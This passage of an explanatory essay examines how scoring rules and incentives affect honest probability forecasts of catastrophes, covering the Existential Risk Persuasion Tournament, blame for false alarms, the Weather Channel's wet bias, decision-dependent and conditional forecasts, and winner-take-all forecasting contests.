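An alternative, *choice matching*, doesn't reward people for adopting the majority view. Each respondent answers a multiple-choice question and predicts how everyone else will answer. Her score depends partly on how accurate the predictions were among people who chose the same answer as she did. If she expects people who share her opinion to see the world as she does, she will also expect their predictions to be the most accurate, so she expects to score best by answering honestly. The proof requires assumptions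 about what respondents believe about one another, such as a shared starting view of how common each opinion is.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The best-known use of reciprocal scoring for forecasts of extinction is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast and discussed the risks from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers in four stages. The tournament defined extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000.

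The median AI expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. The middle half of the AI experts' forecasts ranged from 0.25% to 12%, while three-quarters of the superforecasters gave about 1% or less. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, despite payments for persuading others.

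*Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, a recruitment notice, offered participants $2,000 to $10,000 depending on engagement and accuracy. The organizers couldn't pay anyone for correctly forecasting extinction, so they gave bonuses to participants who both wrote persuasive explanations and predicted other participants' forecasts well. They also rewarded accuracy on nearer events.

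*The Extinction Tournament*, a blog post about the results, asks whether the superforecasters gave low numbers because nobody can be paid or congratulated after extinction. It concludes that the incentives don't explain the disagreement, partly because forecasters had so little to gain from reporting a lower number. Under the $100 survey described above, a forecaster who lowered her report from 3% to 0.4% would have gained 9 cents if humanity survived. Her reputation would also have gained little, because humanity's survival to 2100 would favour the 0.4% forecast over the 3% forecast by a ratio of only 996 to 970.

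The incentives therefore gave participants little reason either to lie about extinction or to be accurate. The bonus for predicting others' answers depended on a separate question, so a participant who privately believed 3% could state 10% as her own view and still collect the bonus by correctly guessing that others would say 1%. Many participants probably wanted to be honest, and *The Extinction Tournament* reasonably argues that at some point one has to trust people with good records. But that trust comes from what readers know about the participants, since the scoring rule did nothing to enforce honesty on this question.

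The participants who best predicted other people's views also gave lower estimates of extinction risk. This may mean that better judges are less worried. Another possibility is that people simply assume others agree with them. Most of the group gave low estimates, so anyone who shared them and made that assumption would have guessed well without special skill. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the participants most worried about AI did overestimate how worried the others were.

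The same paper reports that these participants made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. It suggests that people look for evidence to confirm their views when events are less likely to embarrass them. This is plausible, but a sincere forecaster could show the same pattern if she expected AI to become dangerous only after several more decades of progress.

Even sincere answers may depend on how the organizers ask the question. A commenter on the tournament's announcement pointed to a survey of the public in the full report, in which people's estimates of extinction risk were about six orders of magnitude lower when they were asked for odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, thought the effect would be smaller for the tournament's participants, since most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters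 are used to probabilities.

The published medians could make the next tournament less informative. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that forecasters who are paid to predict one another may start from these figures and adjust them only slightly. Suppose a new participant studies the question for a month and concludes that the probability is 5%. If she expects most of the other team to repeat the superforecasters' 0.38%, her best prediction of its median is also 0.38%. Everyone else can reason the same way, so the figure could persist even if nobody believes it.

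Narayanan and Kapoor think this is especially likely for AI. The case for reciprocal scoring assumes that working harder brings forecasters closer to the truth, and that they have no better way of predicting one another. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the first assumption because they see little evidence about AI extinction for forecasters to find. The published medians undermine the second because forecasters can use them to predict one another. Organizers could reduce the problem by keeping results secret between rounds, but then policymakers couldn't use them. They could also ask for personal beliefs separately, as the 2022 tournament did, but they would again have no way to reward honest answers.

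### Scoring nearer questions

An organizer can also use an ordinary proper score on events whose outcomes will be known within a few years. Participants will almost certainly be alive to collect, and a wrong answer will soon lower their score. But the score can test only how likely a forecaster thinks the nearer event is, not how likely she thinks extinction would be if that event happened, which may be where most of the disagreement lies. When the organizers asked superforecasters after the tournament to suppose that human-level AI would arrive by 2070, their median probability of extinction rose only from 0.38% to 1%.

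The Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes a later attempt to find questions that would resolve sooner and settle the disagreement. The 22 participants were in two groups, one of which gave an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 a 20% chance and the other 0.12%. Karger put the initial gap at about 25 percentage points in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). He said the best question they found with an answer due by 2030 would be expected to close only about one point of that gap.

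One of the most informative questions was whether an independent body would conclude that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics said that such a finding would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only about a 1% chance by 2030. Without it, their estimate should fall only to about 0.09%, so they expected to learn little from the answer. Both groups thought that AI would probably surpass people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. They also gave fairly similar chances, 40% and 30%, to a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years. Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing, over a period that extends beyond any question closing in 2030.

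Questions that resolve sooner can at least show whose judgment has been better so far. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares superforecasters and experts on 38 questions from 2022 that had been settled by mid-2025, and finds that the two groups performed about equally well overall. Those results give a reader no reason to prefer either 0.38% or 3%. The institute also plans to measure whether people who were accurate about 2024 are also accurate about 2030 and 2050. That should show how well forecasting skill lasts over longer periods, but researchers can make the comparison only if humanity survives, so they will never observe a case in which the most pessimistic forecasters were right about extinction.

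## Blame, influence and contests

A forecaster who publishes a probability of catastrophe usually stands to gain or lose more than a score. Colleagues may call her an alarmist if nothing happens. A minister may act on her number, or a tournament may give its whole prize to whoever finishes first. Any of these violates the second condition for honest reporting, that her report affects her only through her score.

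### Blame from both sides

Suppose readers blame a forecaster more the further her report was from what happened. If there is no catastrophe, a report of r costs her a·r points, and if there is one, it costs her m(1 − r). Adding this blame to her Brier score and setting the derivative to zero gives her best report:

r = q + [mq − a(1 − q)]/2,

or zero if the formula gives a negative number.

| Blame for a false alarm (a) | Blame for a miss (m) | Best report at a credence of 2% |
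|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.5% |
| 0.01 | 0.49 | 2.0% |
| 0.01 | 5 | 6.5% |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

A forecaster with a credence of 2% thinks the event is 49 times as likely not to happen as to happen, so blame for a miss has to be 49 times as heavy as blame for a false alarm before the two pressures balance. If the blame is equal, she has the same incentive as under the linear score, which rewards rounding small credences down to zero. If the event is human extinction, nobody will be left to blame her for a miss, so she has only blame for a false alarm to fear.

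In *Crying wolf* (2024), Caviola, Coleman and colleagues found this fear in ten studies with 5,342 participants. In one study, 397 Americans imagined being experts who saw a 5% chance of a deadly new virus appearing within three years. They could warn society and recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine, money that would be wasted if the virus never appeared. On a scale from 1 to 7, their willingness to warn averaged 4.56 under their own names and 5.25 anonymously.

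Another study described two storms with about the same expected number of deaths. One would kill 100 million people but had only a 1% chance of happening, while the other would kill one million and was 99% likely. Participants were more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income to give the warning anonymously when the storm was unlikely. Five hundred AI researchers likewise worried more about criticism for warning of an unlikely but severe AI risk than of a likely, moderate one. They may be right to worry, because people judged a warning less justifiable if the danger hadn't materialized, as did a sample of judges and lawyers.

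These scenarios were hypothetical and the differences were modest. Participants were also asked whether they would warn, a yes-or-no decision, rather than what probability they would report. Someone who would never write an alarming article might still answer 5% in a survey. An institution could routinely ask its experts for such probabilities, so that nobody has to volunteer a warning about an unlikely danger. Caviola and colleagues recommend anonymous warning systems.

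Stating the probability seems to help as well. In one of the ten studies, when the danger never came, participants trusted the warner more and blamed her less if she had said how likely it was. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports that Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn found people were more likely to trust and follow warnings of snow or icy roads that included a probability.

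*The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* argues that listeners shouldn't stop trusting someone who gave a disaster a small chance just because it didn't happen. If a boy honestly gives a 5% chance of a wolf on each of ten nights, his forecasts imply about a 60% chance that no wolf comes. If he says 50% every night to get attention, they imply only about a one in a thousand chance of ten quiet nights, so after ten such nights the villagers have good reason to stop listening.

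### The wet bias

Weather forecasters may face more blame for failing to predict rain than for predicting rain that never comes. Curry (2012), in *the weatherman is not a moron*, quotes an article by Nate Silver about the Weather Channel, an American broadcaster. Silver wrote that for years, when the channel gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained only about 5% of the time. His explanation was that viewers don't mind an unexpectedly fine day but curse the forecaster if rain ruins their picnic. He quoted Bruce Rose, a former vice president of the channel, as saying it would probably be in trouble if its rain forecasts were unbiased.

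Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, measured this "wet bias" over 14 months at 42 places in the United States. When the channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained 5.5% of the time. Multiplying the odds by about 4.3 would turn an honest 5.5% into 20%. The same multiplier would turn an honest 13% into 40%, but the channel's same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated, so if fear of blame caused the bias, it affected only the low forecasts.

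Bickel and Kim, who had worked closely with Rose to understand the channel's methods, suggested that the bias came from how the channel produced its forecasts. The channel's meteorologists didn't set the probability directly. They changed a description, such as "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and a computer then adjusted the probability to match. The software used 29% as the cutoff for a dry forecast and seems to have treated probabilities below it as nearly equivalent. Forecasts eight days ahead, which people rarely edited, overstated the chance of rain by about five percentage points on average, as much as same-day forecasts. Viewers' complaints may have given the channel little reason to fix the problem, but these figures can't show that the complaints caused it.

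Whether forecasters shade a probability up or down depends on who would blame them for a mistake. Viewers lose little by carrying an umbrella on a dry day, so they forgive false alarms about rain. Taxpayers who have paid $10 billion for an unused vaccine may be less forgiving.

Some people claim that high estimates of AI risk signal commitment to preventing a catastrophe. That is plausible in groups that admire such commitment, but in groups that find the worry silly, a wish to fit in would lower the estimates. Both kinds of group exist. Researchers could test for both effects by asking some people for their probabilities publicly and others anonymously. Until someone does, a reader who suspects signalling has a reason to give an estimate less weight, but can't tell how far to correct it.

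### Does severity itself raise the estimate?

People might also overstate the chance of a terrible event because its severity distorts their beliefs. In *Estimating the probability of negative events*, Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009) gave participants an unambiguous, objective representation of a probability. Participants still judged a controllable event more likely when it was extremely bad than when it was more neutral.

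If severity had raised their credences, a proper scoring rule couldn't correct the error, because it rewards people for reporting whatever they believe. Harris and colleagues explain the result by the unequal consequences of error. If people can do something about an event, underestimating its probability may be worse than overestimating it, so they lean towards the less harmful error. The hospital's forecaster did the same when she recommended 100 hours of fuel. On this explanation, severity raised the participants' answers without biasing their underlying estimates.

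A survey respondent could therefore shift her answer without noticing, because she heard "how likely is it?" as "how seriously should we take it?" If Harris and colleagues are right, the effect of severity should shrink when somebody else decides what to do about the event and a proper scoring rule determines participants' pay. If it didn't shrink, that would be evidence that severity affects beliefs as well as reports.

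### Reports that change a decision

Suppose a government will adopt a safety policy if a forecaster reports a probability of at least 5%. She believes the probability is 2%, and she would like the policy. Reporting 5% adds only 0.03² = 0.0009 to her expected Brier loss. In a survey that pays $100 per point of Brier score, that is 9 cents, so even a slight wish for the policy makes exaggerating worthwhile.

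If the policy is worth V points to her, she gains by reporting 5% whenever her credence is less than √V below 5%. If it is worth just over 0.0025 points, or 25 cents, to each forecaster, everyone with a credence below 5% has an incentive to report exactly 5%, even someone who thinks the catastrophe is impossible. Organizers could raise the payments, but if she would give $1,000 to see the policy adopted, they would have to pay more than $1.1 million per point to remove her incentive to misreport.

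*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier) proposes a *compensation rule*, which gives the expert an ordinary proper score minus whatever she gains from the decision her report brings about. If the policy is worth one point to the forecaster, the organizers deduct one point whenever she reports 5% or more. The benefit and the deduction cancel, so her best report is 2% again. Boutilier proves that every proper rule for such an expert has this form. She doesn't need to know the government's threshold when she reports, as long as she can check afterwards which decision it took.

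The organizers need to know exactly what the policy is worth to her. If they deduct 1 point and the true value is 1.001, the remaining 0.001 is still more than the 0.0009 she loses by shading her forecast, so she reports 5%. Few people will be frank about how much they want a policy when their answer determines how much is deducted from their pay.

Even if organizers know her interests only partially, they can limit how far she misreports and how much the decision maker loses. Boutilier shows that these limits are tighter if the rule penalizes misreports heavily near the point where the decision changes. Suppose the organizers moved all the Brier score's weight, as described earlier, to thresholds between 4% and 5%. Reporting 5% at a credence of 2% would then lose her an average of 0.05 points, over fifty times as much as before. In practice, they would have to leave some weight elsewhere,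 or she would have no reason to distinguish 10% from 50%.

### The case for exaggerating

A forecaster might think exaggeration is justified because the public may treat 2% as zero and, if the policy would save many lives, 9 cents is too little reason to report honestly. This is a serious argument for a single warning to people who will take it at face value, but it requires her to be right about the policy as well as the probability. If she thinks the government should act at 1%, she can argue openly for that threshold, and the minister can respond with what he knows about the policy's cost.

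Exaggeration also stops working once ministers expect it. Suppose the minister knows that every forecaster values the policy at 0.0025 points. He wants to act only when a forecaster believes at least 5%, so he announces that he will act only on reports of 10% or more. Nobody will exaggerate by more than five percentage points, so only forecasters who believe at least 5% will report 10%. Those who exaggerate gain nothing, because he responds to them as he would have if everyone had been honest. The only forecaster who loses influence is one who believes 7% and says so, because he now ignores her.

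In practice the minister won't know how much each forecaster exaggerates. He may discount too little and adopt policies he shouldn't, with the harm to users described earlier, or discount too much and ignore sincere warnings. A forecaster who exaggerates therefore reduces the trust that she and her colleagues will need for later forecasts.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

So far, the policy has changed what the forecaster gains but not the chance she is forecasting. Now suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 20% if the government does nothing and 2% if it adopts the policy. The government still adopts the policy only if she reports at least 5%. Any such report lowers the chance to 2%, and any lower report leaves it at 20%, so no report can match the resulting chance.

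The blog post *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* uses this problem to explain why climate scientists often sound more alarming in the media than in their papers. If their public predictions took into account the policies that governments will probably adopt, they might weaken the worry that leads governments to adopt those policies.

A forecaster who cares only about her Brier score should report 5% in this example. The government then acts, and her expected score is 0.0205, compared with 0.0520 if she reports 20% and 0.1924 if she reports 2%. She wants the policy only because it makes the outcome easier to predict.

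A commenter on the post noted that a consistent forecast always exists if the chance responds smoothly to the report. Suppose the government cuts the risk from 20% by one percentage point for each point in the forecaster's report. If she reports 10%, the chance becomes 10%, and her forecast is accurate. But she gets a better expected score by reporting 18%, which lowers the chance to 2%. Her expected score is then 0.045, compared with 0.090 for reporting 10% (lower is better). When a warning reduces the danger, a forecaster can improve her expected score by warning too strongly, even under a strictly proper scoring rule.

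The post recommends *conditional* forecasts, which state the probability given a particular response. The forecaster would report two figures, 20% if the government does nothing and 2% if it adopts the policy. Publishing these figures may change which response the government chooses, but it doesn't make either figure wrong. The minister can also compare them to see how much the policy would help, which isn't possible with a single figure. The post suggests that some disagreement about AI risk arises because people assume different responses without saying so. Two forecasters who agree on both conditional figures could report 20% and 2% if one assumes governments will do nothing and the other assumes they will act.

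The organizers have to word conditional questions carefully, because a government's action can be evidence of danger. If a government would adopt a policy only after a frightening near miss, a catastrophe might be more likely in cases where the policy exists, even though the policy reduces the risk. The organizers should ask what would happen if the government adopted the policy for reasons unrelated to the danger.

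### Scoring forecasts for each option

Conditional forecasts are hard to score because nobody sees what would have happened under the option the government rejected. A forecaster who wants the government to adopt a policy can report a 60% chance of a bad outcome without it when she believes the chance is 20%. If the government adopts the policy, that forecast can't be scored.

Even a forecaster who doesn't care about the policy can have a reason to mislead. Suppose one option has a 40% chance of failure and another has a 95% chance. The government will choose the option with the lower reported risk and score her forecast for that option alone. If she is honest, it chooses the first option, and she expects a Brier score of 0.24. If she claims that the first option has a 99% chance of failure, it chooses the second, and she expects a better score of 0.0475 because that option's outcome is easier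 to predict.

Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, describe all the rules that avoid this problem for an expert who cares only about her score. To make honesty about every option strictly best, the government has to choose partly at random. Suppose it chooses the option with the lower reported risk 99% of the time and the other 1% of the time. It can then divide the score by the probability of the choice it made, so the score for the rare choice is multiplied by 100. Each option then has the same weight in her expected score, however likely the government is to choose it. She can't gain by steering the choice, so her best report for each option is her credence.

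The government has to know and announce the odds, and it has to accept that one time in a hundred it will take the option it thinks is worse. Few governments would agree to that if the worse option risked a catastrophe.

A government that always takes the option that looks better can still reward a sound recommendation and an honest forecast for that option. Chen and Kash discuss a rule by Othman and Sandholm that equals the ordinary Brier reward plus one point if the chosen option succeeds. In the example above, honest advice would earn 0.36 points on average, and steering the government to the second option would earn 0.0025.

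Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* shows that rules of this kind give or sell the expert shares in the decision maker's project. Under the Othman and Sandholm rule, each share pays one point if the chosen option succeeds, and the price rises as she buys more. If she thinks success has a 60% chance, she stops buying when the next share costs 0.6 points. The number she buys reveals her probability of success, and owning shares gives her a reason to recommend the option most likely to succeed.

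This works for the probability of success because the option can only succeed or fail. With more possible outcomes, the shares reveal only how good she expects the result to be on average. She has no strict incentive to say whether she expects a 2% chance of losing 1,000 or a 20% chance of losing 100. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a decision maker can't strictly reward that detail without giving her a reason to make worse recommendations. The minister may therefore be unable to pay one expert both to recommend the best policy and to report the probability of a catastrophe.

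Selling shares also requires that the decision maker can measure how well things turned out and that the expert has no other interest in the choice. If there are several experts, none should be able to bet against the project, because anyone who did would profit from its failure.

### Contests with one prize

Tournament organizers often give a prize only to the forecaster with the best total score, because one large prize attracts more attention than small payments to everyone and is easier to pay. A contestant then wants to maximize the chance of finishing first, which may require reporting a different probability from the one with the best expected score.

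*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two forecasters, one who believes an event is 80% likely and one who believes it is 90% likely. If both report honestly, the 80% forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks is 20% likely. If she instead reports more than 90%, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks is 80% likely. In a 2007 model by Lichtendahl and Winkler, two forecasters who care about finishing first as well as about their scores typically report more extreme probabilities than they believe.

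With many contestants and a rare event, readers can learn even less about anyone's beliefs from the reports. Suppose a hundred people enter a contest whose only question is whether an AI catastrophe will happen, and each believes the chance is 2%. If 98 of them write 0 and two write 100%, each has a 1% chance of winning, and none can do better by changing only her own answer. Anyone who honestly wrote 2% would be certain to lose. The hundred reports still average 2%. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 result that, under some assumptions, simple averages of strategic forecasts are more accurate than those of honest ones. They add that more advanced ways of combining forecasts do better than simple averaging in practice and can benefit from honest reports.

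Contestants do behave strategically. After winning a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball games, Andrew Landgraf explained that he had modelled his competitors' likely submissions as well as the games. He then searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize.

Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, show that a clear leader may gain by hedging, which here means moving her reports towards those of her rivals. This contradicts the common assumption that contestants will be roughly honest if there are enough questions. Suppose she knows which outcome of each question has a 90% chance, while her rivals know nothing and always report 50%. If she reports 90%, she loses if the less likely outcome happens on more than 30% of the questions. If she reports 70%, she loses only if that happens on more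 than 40%. Reporting 70% therefore makes her more likely to win, although it worsens her expected score.

The benefit of hedging can be very small. With 32 questions, it lowers her chance of losing from about 0.08% to less than 0.001%, so a slight preference for honesty might outweigh it. A forecaster who is far behind has the opposite incentive, because more extreme reports give her a better chance of an unusually good score. Monroe and colleagues find that two contestants will be roughly honest if both think they could win and are unsure enough about each other's reports and the outcomes.

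Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty strictly best unless it picks the winner partly by chance. Their solution is a lottery. Each of n contestants starts with a 1/n chance of the prize. The organizers score every forecast under a proper rule with rewards between 0 and 1, then adjust each contestant's chance by

(1/n) × (her score − the average score of the others).

Her report doesn't affect the others' scores, so she has the best chance of winning when her own expected score is highest, which happens when she reports her credence. Her attitude to risk doesn't matter, as with other payments in lottery tickets.

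The drawback is that contestants have only a weak incentive to report their true credences. With a hundred contestants and one question, a contestant who reports 10% when her credence is 2% lowers her chance of winning by 0.0064/100, an expected loss of $64 if the prize is $1 million. The most accurate forecaster also has only a slightly better chance of winning than the rest. If there are many questions, the organizers can run a separate lottery for each one and give the prize to whoever wins the most. The most accurate forecaster's chance of winning the prize then approaches 100% as the number of questions grows.

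That version requires the questions to be independent and the contestants to treat them as independent. Questions about AI are often related, because one unexpected advance could change the answers to many of them. For related questions, Witkowski and colleagues' basic method averages each contestant's chances over all the questions and holds a single lottery. Contestants still do best by reporting honestly, but the prize will often go to someone other than the best forecaster.
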